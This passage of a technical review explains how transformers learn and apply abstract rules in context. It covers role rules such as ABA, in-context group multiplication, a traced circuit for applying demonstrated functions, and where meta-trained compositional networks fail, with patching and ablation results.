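The flip rate also depends on how long training lasts. In networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, it rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. These networks first learned a solution that was good enough for new prompts of the same kind and only later developed a shared representation of roles. Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution and has to learn the rule directly, though this takes more training steps.

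Binding showed a similar pattern. Li and Webb trained networks on prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", and swapped the binding IDs instead of the roles. The flip rate fell from 100% without bias to 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute.

### Rotation in the small networks

The small transformers infer the rule much as Llama does, but they apply it differently. Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in them. At the last position, the early layers store the query token with role A in one subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) and the query token with role B in a separate one. The output reads from only one of these subspaces. Under one of the rules, the middle layers rotate the residual stream vector so that the other token moves into the subspace that the output reads.

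As a two-dimensional example, suppose the vector is (a, b), where a represents the A token and b the B token, and the output is the second number. Under ABB, the network leaves the vector unchanged, so the output is b. Under ABA, it rotates the vector by 90 degrees to (−b, a), so the output is a. The real subspaces have more dimensions, and Li and Webb describe the change as nearly linear.

They tested this account with a classifier that predicts which query token is the answer. It was trained only on ABA prompts, where the answer always has role A, so it could learn to recognise either the answer or the role. On ABB prompts, where the answer has role B, the classifier always picked the token with role A up to layer 4, and always picked the answer from layer 7 onwards. The network therefore converts roles into an answer between those layers. This evidence comes from reading activations, and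 blocking the rotation would test more directly whether the answer depends on it.

Li and Webb suspect that networks need more rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, before they develop the later heads found in Llama. Their prompts had a single example, so the networks did not need to combine evidence from several. Their results on training data therefore explain more about how a network learns to infer a rule than about how Llama applies one.

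### Networks without attention

A network can reach a high flip rate without attention, although attention seems well suited to this task because it compares tokens directly. When Li and Webb removed several of attention's features in turn, the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the whole prompt as one long vector. With 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. Role-token bias and vocabulary size affected both networks similarly.

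A flip in the perceptron is weaker evidence about roles than a flip in a transformer. The perceptron has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb changed its entire hidden state, including the part that produces the answer. The result shows that the network has a rule signal common to all tokens, but not that it assigns a role to the third token. Li and Webb say they do not know how it implements the rule.

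Li and Webb's perceptron had an easier test than the one in an earlier proof that seems to conflict with this result. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) showed that classical perceptrons cannot learn such rules for symbols that never appear in training, however much data they have. Suppose the task is to tell whether two symbols are the same, and C and D are both new. Swapping C and D in the second position only would leave the training data unchanged, so training gives the network no reason to treat CC differently from CD. In Li and Webb's test, every token had appeared in training, though sometimes in another role. Their perceptron also uses the same learned vector for a token wherever it appears, which makes repeated tokens easier to recognise.

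For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that varied data can be enough even for new symbols. When the answer is a number, such as +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with a probability close to 1 − δ for large n. Here n is the number of training samples and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one token fills a slot in a template. If the most common token appears in 1% of a template's samples, ρ is 100, and halving the second term takes four times as much diversity. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that varied data matters, but the theorem is about very wide one-layer transformers in which only the last layer learns.

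It also doesn't cover ABA, where the answer is itself a symbol. For such tasks, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with very large embeddings fail even to copy a symbol that did not appear in training. Recognising a pattern among new symbols is thus easier than producing one of them. This may partly explain why Smolensky and colleagues' trained transformer failed on templates with unfamiliar symbols. All of Llama's tokens appeared many times in its training data, so it does not face this problem.

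### How much two patterns can show

The rules ABA and ABB differ only in whether the model must copy the first or the second token of the query. Wessel describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". On this description, the role A means "column 1". Because the token with role A always comes first, experiments with these two rules cannot distinguish an abstract variable from a pointer to a column. They do show that models detect sameness between arbitrary tokens, carry the result over to new tokens and use it as a pointer, which a table of associations between tokens could not do.

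Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two richer tasks. In the letter task, the example "[i j k] [i j l]" moves the last letter one step forward in the alphabet. Copying can't produce the new letter, and patching suggests that MLPs after the retrieval heads make the change. In the other task, the model must give a synonym or antonym of a word. Heads that scored high as symbolic induction heads for synonyms tended to score low for antonyms, with a correlation of −0.63. Different heads may therefore carry out the same three stages for different relations, rather than one circuit handling every rule.

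Another doubt is whether symbolic induction heads represent a rule the same way across prompt formats. Yang and colleagues found that these are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven word relations from prompts in different formats. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

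The difference changed Llama 3.1 70B's output. In one case, the model had to continue a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers began with one. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent a relation similarly across formats. A vector built from these heads using multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. But these heads generally had weaker effects, and in this model their top 20 did not overlap with the top 20 heads that produce function vectors.

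These experiments used relations between words, so they do not directly test the roles in ABA. Yang and colleagues' classifier worked on new tokens, but always in the same layout of three tokens separated by "^", so the roles could still depend on how the prompt arranges the tokens.

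## Working out what symbols mean from how they combine

Rules such as ABA depend only on where tokens repeat. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a network sees examples of how unknown symbols multiply and must predict a product it has not seen.

The symbols stand for the elements of finite groups. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, meaning (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity.

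Todd and colleagues used two families of groups. The cyclic group Cₙ works like addition modulo n, so in C₄ the elements are 0 to 3 and 3 + 2 gives 1. The dihedral group Dₙ contains the n rotations and n flips of a regular polygon. The order of these operations can matter, because turning a triangle and then flipping it doesn't give the same result as flipping it first.

### A new code for every sequence

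Suppose that k, m, r and t stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in C₄. A short sequence might then be:

```
mm=r, tr=m, rr=k, mr=
```

The answer is t, because 1 + 2 = 3. But the network isn't given the letters' meanings, which are reassigned at random for each sequence, so m could stand for 0 or a flip of a pentagon in the next one. In the network of Exoo and colleagues, the MLP could add numbers as points on a circle because the token 47 always stood for the same number, but a letter in this task has no fixed value to place on a circle.

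The answer can still be found by elimination. In a group, if y and z are different, then xy and xz are different, and so are yx and zx. Since mm is r, mr cannot be r. Since tr is m and rr is k, mr cannot be m or k. If the group has only the four elements shown, mr must be t.

Todd and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer on sequences of 200 such facts, written with 16 letters. The groups were C₃ to C₁₀ and D₃ to D₅, and one sequence could mix several groups, each with its own letters. For the main test, they removed the queried fact (xy=) and its reverse (yx=) from the earlier part of the sequence. The network still reached near-perfect accuracy, but it needed more facts for larger groups, including about 200 for D₅, which has ten elements. Networks trained on more groups per sequence tended to do better on this test and to learn it sooner.

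### Copying an earlier answer

With 200 facts, the network can answer about 90% of ordinary queries by copying, without doing any algebra. Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that do this copying by patching each head's output from a sequence with a copyable answer into a sequence without one. Head 3.6, in the last layer (numbering starts at 0), raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08.

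The same head also copies from reversed facts, using rm=t to answer mr=. Its average effect in these cases was 0.48, and again no other head had a strong effect. If the sequence contains both the exact fact and its reverse, the head attends to the exact one.

Copying the answer from the reversed fact always works in cyclic groups but often fails in dihedral groups. On dihedral sequences that contained only the reversed fact, the token that head 3.6 promoted most was correct 32.5% of the time, but it was the token the head attended to most in 97% of cases. The head also promotes inserted false answers. When Todd and colleagues added kc=j to a sequence containing kc=f, the head attended to both answers and promoted both.

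The whole network does much better than this head: with 50 or more facts, it scored 98–100% on sequences that contain the reversed fact but not the exact one. Todd and colleagues say on the project's web page that the network's other mechanisms refine the prediction in such cases, but they did not test this directly.

### Recognising the identity

In a group, the single fact tk=t is enough to show that k is the identity, because no other element leaves t unchanged. The answer to mk= is therefore m.

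Todd and colleagues found that the network uses two heads to do this. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both letters in the query. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that reveal which letter is the identity and lowers that letter's score, leaving the other letter as the answer.

The first step can be switched on and off. In the output of the last attention layer, the direction with the most variation separates queries that contain the identity from those that don't. Adding this direction to 5,000 sequences without the identity in the query made the network answer with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, with nearly equal scores for both. When a false fact also made the left letter look like the identity, the network chose the right letter in 96.1% of cases, and it chose the left letter in 79.6% of cases when the false fact made the right one look like the identity.

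A false identity fact alone usually made the network answer incorrectly. Subtracting the direction instead of adding it restored the correct answer in 97.0% of cases, so the direction affects the answer.

### Eliminating answers

For other queries, the network eliminates answers much as in the example with t. Todd and colleagues describe this as subtracting one set from another:

possible answers = closure − cancelled answers

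The closure is the set of letters that have appeared in facts with either query letter, and so belong to the same group. The cancelled answers are the answers in earlier facts that have the same left letter or the same right letter as the query. In the example, the query mr= has the closure {m, r, t, k} and the cancelled answers {r, m, k}.

Two heads do part of the cancelling by lowering the scores of the letters they attend to. Head 3.2 places 74.4% of its attention on the answers of facts with the same left letter, and head 3.4 places 57.1% on the answers of facts with the same right letter.

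To test the subtraction, Todd and colleagues looked for a set of directions in the last attention layer that carries only the closure. They trained these directions on pairs of sequences so that patching them from the first sequence into the second would produce the answer expected from the first's closure and the second's cancelled answers. With 16 directions, this worked in 99.8% of cases. A separate set of 16 directions did the same for the cancelled answers, but only when the query did not contain the identity. When queries containing the identity were included, accuracy reached only about 75%, which is further evidence that the network handles the identity differently.

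The transformer trained on Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) uses a similar method. Attention heads in its middle layers focus on particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the scores of digits already there and raising those of missing digits. The resemblance makes sense because a group's multiplication table, like a solved Sudoku grid, contains each symbol exactly once in every row and column.

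Elimination could also correct the copying head. Let p rotate a triangle by a third of a turn and let s flip it, with ps=u and sp=v. If the sequence contains sp=v and the query is ps=, head 3.6 wrongly promotes v. But the fact pu=v rules out v, so head 3.2 should lower v's score. The two heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output, and the prediction would depend on which effect is larger. Removing heads 3.2 and 3.4 on dihedral sequences would test whether the copying errors return.

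### How much the strategies explain

Todd and colleagues wrote each strategy as a short Python program and counted how many queries it could answer. They ran the programs in the order below, each only on the queries that earlier programs had not answered. The percentages are averages over sequences of different lengths.

| Strategy | Ordinary sequences | Sequences without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the exact fact | 67.9% | none |
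| Copying the reversed fact | 12.1% | none |
| Recognising the identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Elimination | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Chaining by associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All five | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The network's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The network may not solve the same queries as the programs, even though their totals are close to its accuracy. Without copying, identity and elimination cover 67.8% of queries, so the network must get at least 19.5 points of its 87.3% accuracy in other ways. Chaining covers 16.9%, but the network is bad at chaining, so part of its accuracy probably comes from something the programs leave out.

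One candidate is partial elimination. The program for elimination counts a query as solved only if exactly one letter remains. If two remain, a network that picks one at random will still be right half the time.

### Chaining facts

Associativity makes it possible to answer a query from facts that don't directly involve it. In C₄ with the letters used earlier, the facts tt=r, mt=k and kt=t are enough to answer mr=:

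mr = m(tt) = (mt)t = kt = t

Todd and colleagues built separate tests for each strategy, with sequences that contain the facts it needs. The network did well on all but this one:

| Facts in the sequence | 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed fact | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Elimination | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
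| Associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

Accuracy on associativity was also the last to improve in training. The network first learned which letters belong together, then copying, then identity and elimination at about the same time. Todd and colleagues think the 60.2% accuracy shows that the network partially learned associativity. But the network may not have learned associativity at all, since partial elimination could also produce scores above chance, and they did no patching experiments on associativity.

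Chaining is harder than the other strategies because each lookup depends on the one before. The network would have to find a pair that gives r, combine m with the first letter of that pair, and then combine the result with the second letter. In a group of n elements, n different pairs give r, and the sequence may contain the facts needed for the other two steps with only one of these pairs.

Transformers can in principle combine many group elements in few layers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) cites a proof that the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with sequence length, because a network can combine neighbouring elements in parallel. But that proof concerns a network built for a known multiplication table, whereas here the network has to find every product in the prompt with only four layers.

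### Unfamiliar multiplication tables

During training, the network had seen two of the five groups with eight elements, C₈ and D₄. It did about as well on the other three, even with copying ruled out. This is a success on new combinations, because the network had seen the laws behind these three groups' tables but not the tables themselves.

Todd and colleagues also tried structures that keep only some of the group laws:

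| Structure | What it must satisfy | Accuracy without copying |
|---|---|---|
| New groups | All group laws | Near-perfect |
| Semigroup | Associativity | High, given enough facts |
| Quasigroup | Each element once per row and column | At most 50% |
| Magma | Nothing beyond closure | Near zero |

If a table follows no rule, no program could infer a missing entry, because the other entries give no information about it. The result for magmas therefore doesn't show a flaw in the network.

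Quasigroups are more informative because elimination is valid for them. On quasigroup sequences where elimination leaves a single answer, accuracy rose to as much as 100% with around 50 facts. The elimination mechanism therefore works outside groups, and the low overall score suggests that the network normally relies on other properties of groups as well. According to *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026), every associative quasigroup is a group. Chaining can therefore give wrong answers in any quasigroup that isn't a group. The identity rule can also fail, because in a quasigroup tk=t doesn't show that k leaves any other element unchanged. A misleading fact of this kind was enough to confuse the network in the identity experiments.

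The success on semigroups is harder to interpret. Elimination isn't generally valid for them, because two products in the same row can be equal. Semigroups also range from ordinary groups to tables in which every product is the same element, and some are very easy to predict. Todd and colleagues did not trace how the network solves semigroup problems.

### The strategies as a program

The strategies work under different conditions. Copying the exact fact works for any multiplication table, while copying the reversed fact works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The identity rule works for all groups. Elimination works for all quasigroups, including groups, but only if the facts have already shown every element that could be the answer.

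The first example, mm=r, tr=m, rr=k, does not meet this last condition unless the group is known to have four elements. The same facts also hold in C₆ with m=1, r=2, k=4 and t=5. There, mr is 3, which has no letter in the sequence yet, so elimination would wrongly give t. To be right whenever the facts determine the answer, a program would have to consider every group that fits the facts and answer only if the result is the same in all of them. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the network does this. It seems to add up the support that several rules give each letter, and the total usually favours the right letter when there are enough facts.

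Extra true facts should never make a valid program less accurate. But the network's score on the elimination test falls from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200, and on C₃ its accuracy without copying starts to fall after 25 facts. This may be because long sequences in which copying is impossible were rare in training.

The network may also be limited to the letters it was trained on. It uses 16 directions for the closure, which matches the number of letters, and classifiers trained to detect one letter in these directions performed at chance on the others. The network thus appears to represent each letter separately. This works however the letters are assigned to group elements, but a 17th letter would need its own representation, which the network would probably have to learn in training.

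## Applying a demonstrated function to new arguments

In the algebra task, the network has to work out an operation from many separate facts. A simpler task fully specifies a function with one example, then asks the network to apply it to new arguments. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced how a small transformer does this, head by head. They found that it moves colours by position and has no single internal representation of the function.

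### One episode

A shortened prompt, or episode, looks like this:

```
A S B | D = pink | A = red | B = blue | B S D = pink blue pink
```

The question, "A S B", comes first. The rest is the support set, which gives the definitions needed to answer it. A, B and D are primitives, symbols that stand for colours, and S is a function. In "B S D = pink blue pink", B stands for blue and D for pink, so S outputs its second argument, then the first, then the second again. The answer to "A S B" is therefore "blue red blue".

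The task has nine symbols and six colours. Each episode defines three or four symbols as primitives and two to four as functions, and a symbol can be a primitive in one episode and a function in the next. A function takes one or two arguments and outputs two to five colours, all drawn from the colours of its arguments.

The network has an encoder and a decoder, each with two layers. Each layer has eight heads for each type of attention it uses. The encoder reads the prompt, and each position can attend to all the others, including later ones. The decoder writes the answer one colour at a time, beginning with a start token. Its cross-attention heads take queries from the decoder, and keys and values from the encoder.

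After training on 10,000 episodes, the network scored 94% on 2,000 new ones. An earlier version of the paper, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, gave the score as 98%. The test episodes used only familiar symbols but combined primitives and functions in ways that never occurred in training, although single definitions may have appeared there.

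### Unbind, rebind and produce

Tang and colleagues describe the network's method in three steps:

1. Unbind: turn the function's output into positions. In "B S D", B is the first token and D the third, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. Rebind: attach the positions in the question to the new colours. In "A S B", A is first and B is third, so red gets 1 and blue gets 3.
3. Produce: go through 3, 1, 3 and output the colour that now has each position, which gives "blue red blue".

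Two heads in the second encoder layer do the unbinding. In the primitive-retrieval head, each colour in the function's output attends to its symbol on the left of the equals sign and copies that symbol's position in the prompt. In the example, both pinks attend to D (token 19) and the blue attends to B (token 17). In the function-retrieval head, the same colours attend to S (token 18). Subtracting S's position gives +1 for the pinks and −1 for the blue, which shows which argument each colour belongs to. These differences stay the same wherever the definition appears in the prompt. Tang and colleagues suggest that the decoder does the subtraction when it reads these colours.

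Rebinding begins one layer earlier, with the question-broadcast head. Every symbol in the support set attends to its copy in the question and copies the position there, so A gets 1 and B gets 3. No subtraction is necessary because the question always comes first. In the second encoder layer, the primitive-pairing head passes these positions on from symbols to colours. The colour tokens now hold:

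| Colour token | Position from the definition "B S D" | Position from the question "A S B" |
|---|---|---|
| red in "A = red" | none | 1 |
| blue in "B = blue" | none | 3 |
| pink in "D = pink" | none | none, as D is not in the question |
| first pink in the output | 3 | none |
| blue in the output | 1 | 3 |
| second pink in the output | 3 | none |

The blue in the function's output holds two positions, because B is the first argument in the definition and the second argument in the question. The network must keep these positions separate, so it uses one in queries and the other in keys.

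Two cross-attention heads in the decoder produce the answer. In the first decoder layer, the right-hand-side scanner attends to the colours in the function's output one after another and copies their positions from the definition. In the second, the output head looks for a colour with the same position in the question and copies the colour itself:

| Decoder token | Colour the scanner reads | Position it copies | Colour the output head finds |
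|---|---|---|---|
| start | pink | 3 | blue |
| blue | blue | 1 | red |
| red | pink | 3 | blue |

The position works as a pointer, much like the order labels Prakash and colleagues found in Llama. Pink, the colour the scanner reads first, never appears in the answer.

### How path patching found the heads

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, first measuring how much each decoder head contributes directly to the score of the right colour. One head, the output head, stood out. For each of the first three colours of an answer, in more than 90% of cases it attended most strongly to the colour that the network produced next. Two similar heads partly take over for later colours.

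They then had to find out which earlier heads supply its queries and keys. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it does not show which route matters. Path patching tests a single route from a source to a target. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace a circuit in GPT-2. The version here takes three runs:

1. Run the network normally and save all activations.
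2. Run it again with the target's inputs fixed at their saved values, except that the source's contribution is now its average over many prompts. Record the target's new activation.
3. Put the recorded activation into the target and measure what changes.

Tang and colleagues normally averaged out every encoder head except one to test whether that head was enough. For the output head, they measured how often it still attended to the right colour. With the queries frozen, they found that the primitive-pairing head was the main source of the keys. Extending the route by one more step led them to the question-broadcast head.

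The same method failed for the queries because the subtraction needs the positions of both the argument and the function symbol, and no single head provides both. Tang and colleagues therefore found the two retrieval heads by averaging out one head at a time and keeping the rest.

### Removing and swapping positions

To check what the heads carry, Tang and colleagues reduced their outputs to two dimensions. The points formed clusters by position, with one cluster for first arguments and another for second arguments. Ablation then removed these clusters:

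| Heads removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Question-broadcast and one similar head | Question positions disappear from the primitive-pairing head's output |
| Primitive-pairing and one similar head | Question positions in the output head's keys are disrupted |
| Either retrieval head | Definition positions in the scanner's output are disrupted |
| Scanner and two similar heads | Definition positions disappear from the output head's queries |

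With only the two retrieval heads left in the encoder, the scanner still received the definition positions, so these heads are sufficient to supply them.

These ablations show how information reaches the output head, but not how much the answer depends on this route. Removing any single head barely reduced the network's accuracy, because other heads do similar work. Tang and colleagues pruned their circuit until each remaining head had its own role, and they call the result minimal sufficient. They do not report how accurate the network is with only these heads.

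Tang and colleagues tested this account more directly by swapping the positions of A and B where the question-broadcast head reads them, while freezing the output head's queries. If the account is right, the network should then treat the question as "B S A" and answer "red blue red". The output head's attention did move to the swapped colours, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such systematic effect.

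The answers changed much less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, so the network still gave the original answer to most questions. Tang and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to the two other heads that write colours to the output. The edit also targeted only one of the two heads that broadcast question positions, so the other may still have supplied the right ones. The experiment is strong evidence for how the output head selects a colour, but weaker evidence that this circuit accounts for the network's overall behaviour.

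### A function without a vector

This circuit stores the rule "second, first, second" only as positions at three separate colour tokens, which the decoder reads one at a time. The symbol S is just a reference point for measuring those positions. The same heads can therefore apply any rearrangement of the arguments, including one that never occurred in training.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a vector that represents the function as a whole. They trained linear classifiers to identify the function from the network's activations at every token position, but accuracy stayed at chance.

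This result is evidence against a vector that identifies the complete function, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read. The activations can still contain partial information about the rule, which the circuit needs. If every arrangement of two arguments is allowed, there are 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 possible functions with two to five outputs. Half of them begin with the second argument, so reading a 3 at the start token would improve a guess from 1 in 60 to 1 in 30, a gain so small that it could easily be mistaken for chance.

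Large language models have function vectors for many tasks. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted them from prompts that show a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small". They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted each average into prompts whose example answers were scrambled, to see which heads made the right answer more likely. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the task's function vector.

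On prompts with no examples, adding this vector raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

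The two mechanisms suit different kinds of functions. The antonym of a new word isn't in the prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights, and the function vector only triggers that computation. In the colour task, every colour in the answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to move colours. Exoo and colleagues' network uses both kinds of operation, with attention fetching the numbers and the MLP's weights adding them.

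Function vectors also have limits of their own. Todd and colleagues tried to combine tasks by arithmetic, for example

last word's capital = last word + first word's capital − first word

where each term is the vector for a task on a list of words. For this task, the combined vector gave GPT-J an accuracy of 60%, compared with 32% from ten examples. But the same arithmetic for translating the last word into French gave only 6%, compared with 45% from examples.

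*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a closely related kind of injected vector works like a single example. In the paper's simplified model, one example with input x and output y gives the estimate yxᵀ for the whole function. This estimate can only return a multiple of y for any new input, so the vector cannot represent certain one-to-one mappings that need several independent outputs. Dong and colleagues confirmed that it fails on tasks of this kind in real language models.

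Rearranging words is closer to the colour task, and the evidence from language models on it is mixed. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on tasks that included reversing a list. Unlike in the colour network, linear classifiers could identify the task at almost every formatting token, even among nine list tasks with the same vocabulary. However, this classification problem was much easier, because it only involved distinguishing a few fixed tasks.

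Identifying a task is also different from triggering it. Li and colleagues found that vectors that make the model perform a task appear mainly at the colon just before the answer. One such vector was enough to make the model perform some tasks on whole lists. When a prompt combined different tasks, such as an antonym followed by a capital city, the vector usually triggered only the first. Vectors from the commas before the later answers restored 30–46% of those answers.

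A language model could combine the two mechanisms by using a vector to select "reverse" and attention to move the words. Tang and colleagues say both can coexist in larger models, but they studied only small networks and do not establish whether large language models contain a circuit like theirs.

### Inputs the circuit does not explain

Tang and colleagues traced the first network's circuit on questions that apply one function to two arguments and have answers of two to five colours. They also trained a second network, with three layers in each half, on functions with up to five arguments and outputs of up to 16 colours. It scored 96%, and they found the same circuit in it, except that one head did both the primitive pairing and the primitive retrieval. They did not test either network on questions longer than those in its training.

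The account is also incomplete for ordinary questions. The retrieval and pairing heads need the information that pink belongs to D, an assignment that changes between episodes. An earlier component must supply this information, but Tang and colleagues do not identify which one. They also left the MLPs out of their account.

Another gap is how the model chooses which function to apply, since a real episode defines at least two. In one of the paper's examples, the scanner's first step attends to purple, red and yellow, apparently the first colours of three different definitions. Something must then select the function used in the question. The function-retrieval head might help, because it copies the function symbol's identity as well as its position, but no experiment tested this.

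Moving the function symbol, for example from "A S B" to "S A B", reduces accuracy to chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network always treats the second symbol as the function. They do not say whether they moved the symbol in the definitions too. If they changed only the question, the prompt never showed what "S A B" means, and the failure is weaker evidence for their conclusion.

If the definition also becomes "S B D", a program that reads the definition should still succeed, but the circuit should fail. B now comes right after S, and in training that position was always the third token. The circuit would match B with the third token of "S A B", although the first argument is now the second token. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports failures with moved function symbols in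 networks trained on a richer grammar as well.

Some functions would need more than a list of positions. If a definition adds a fixed colour that belongs to neither argument, there is no symbol on the left to copy that colour from. The transformer that Smolensky and colleagues built by hand can add fixed symbols because its template has separate fields for them.

Nested functions are a more serious problem. If the result of "A S B" becomes the first argument of another function, that argument is "blue red blue", a string that appears nowhere in the prompt. The circuit attaches each argument position to the colour of one symbol, so it has nowhere to store the string and no step for computing it first. Willkomm and colleagues similarly note that this work explains a single function application and not a whole grammar.

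## Where meta-trained networks stop applying the rules they were shown

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on a richer version of this colour task, with nested functions. They made the well-known claim that neural networks can learn to combine rules systematically, and concluded that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Two other groups have since given such networks different questions and found that the networks often fail to apply rules that the prompt has just demonstrated.

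### Training on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses a new set of rules in every training episode, whereas ordinary training fits a network to one set. Each episode's grammar assigns colours to four made-up words and functions to three others. The network receives 14 examples and a query, and must output the right colours for the query.

The training episodes stay within fixed limits. A function takes one or two arguments, and its symbol always comes right after the first. Each argument is either a single colour word or a string that can itself contain functions. The output uses every argument and refers to arguments two to eight times in total. No input or output is longer than eight tokens.

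Lake and Baroni tested people and networks on a grammar with these three functions, which have readable names here instead of made-up ones:

| Function | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| thrice | dax thrice | red red red |
| surround | dax surround wif | red green red |
| after | dax after wif | green red |

Suppose the prompt shows "zup" only by itself, as yellow. In "dax surround zup after zup thrice", the left side of "after" gives "red yellow red" and the right side gives "yellow yellow yellow". Since "after" swaps the two sides, the answer is "yellow yellow yellow red yellow red".

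The 25 human participants answered 80.7% of such queries correctly. The best network got all of them right when it gave its most likely answer, and 82.4% when it sampled its answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one colour for each word, because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into its training data. Accuracy averaged 92.9% over ten training runs but varied a lot between them.

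In their supplement, Lake and Baroni also report a test with 26 functions that never appeared in training, each with an output of eight colours. Three versions of the network all scored above 99%.

Lake and Baroni expect MLC to handle queries that differ from the examples in the prompt, but only when the episode resembles those the network practised in training. Their results on SCAN fit this expectation. The network made errors on fewer than 1% of commands that combined familiar words in new ways, but it failed on every command that required a longer output than those in training.

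### New queries in the same grammar

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one of the released networks on new queries in this grammar. They chose a version trained without the human errors because it performed best. They kept the 14 examples, generated 100 new query strings, and ran each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

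The network had trouble with strings such as "dax surround zup after zup thrice". It could handle "zup surround zup after zup thrice", which Lake and Baroni had tested, but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right only 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different reading, in which "surround" applies to everything on its right. The remaining answers fitted no reading.

Accuracy on this string also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the prompt. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A program that looks up each word's colour would be equally accurate in both cases.

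Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might be the problem. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if the other reading also counts as correct. The original test therefore somewhat understated the network's ability. But the order carries no information about the rules, so it should not affect a network that had inferred them.

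### Repeating an item once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with functions that repeat a colour some other number of times. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, although its accuracy fell as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to output it once, and it failed even to reproduce the examples of these two functions that were in the prompt.

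Nine repeats require a longer output than any in training, so that failure may be due to length alone. The failure on a single repeat is more informative, because every colour word produces one colour by itself, so outputs of one colour were common in training. The network can produce such an output but doesn't when a function requires it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on data without any functions of length four. It could not reliably repeat a colour four times, even though it had been trained on shorter and longer repeats. Outputs of four colours would still have appeared in its training, for example from lists of four colour words. The network had apparently learned each number of repeats separately instead of a general rule for repeating a colour n times. Making every length from two to eight equally common in training didn't solve the problem, and the network then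 had trouble generalising at all.

### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned to combine rules:

1. Benchmark evidence is high accuracy on new queries generated in the same way as the training queries.
2. Behavioural evidence comes from changing one property of the queries or rules at a time and checking whether the network still applies the rules.
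3. Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it predicts the network's answers.

They tested only the first two levels, which can reveal failures but cannot prove that a network applies its rules systematically.

Willkomm and colleagues trained a transformer the way Lake and Baroni did and got 95.2% on the benchmark, which has 2,000 queries from 200 episodes. Doubling the network's width added only 2.1 percentage points, so a lack of capacity does not seem to explain the remaining errors.

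Little in the benchmark is structurally new. If the words that name the functions are ignored, 178 of the 200 grammars use three function forms that had already appeared together in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, by an overlapping team, had already raised this objection, but counted 179. Most queries are also simple, with about three quarters applying at most one function. The transformer scored above 99% on queries without functions, but only 74.0% when the outermost function took two strings of any length.

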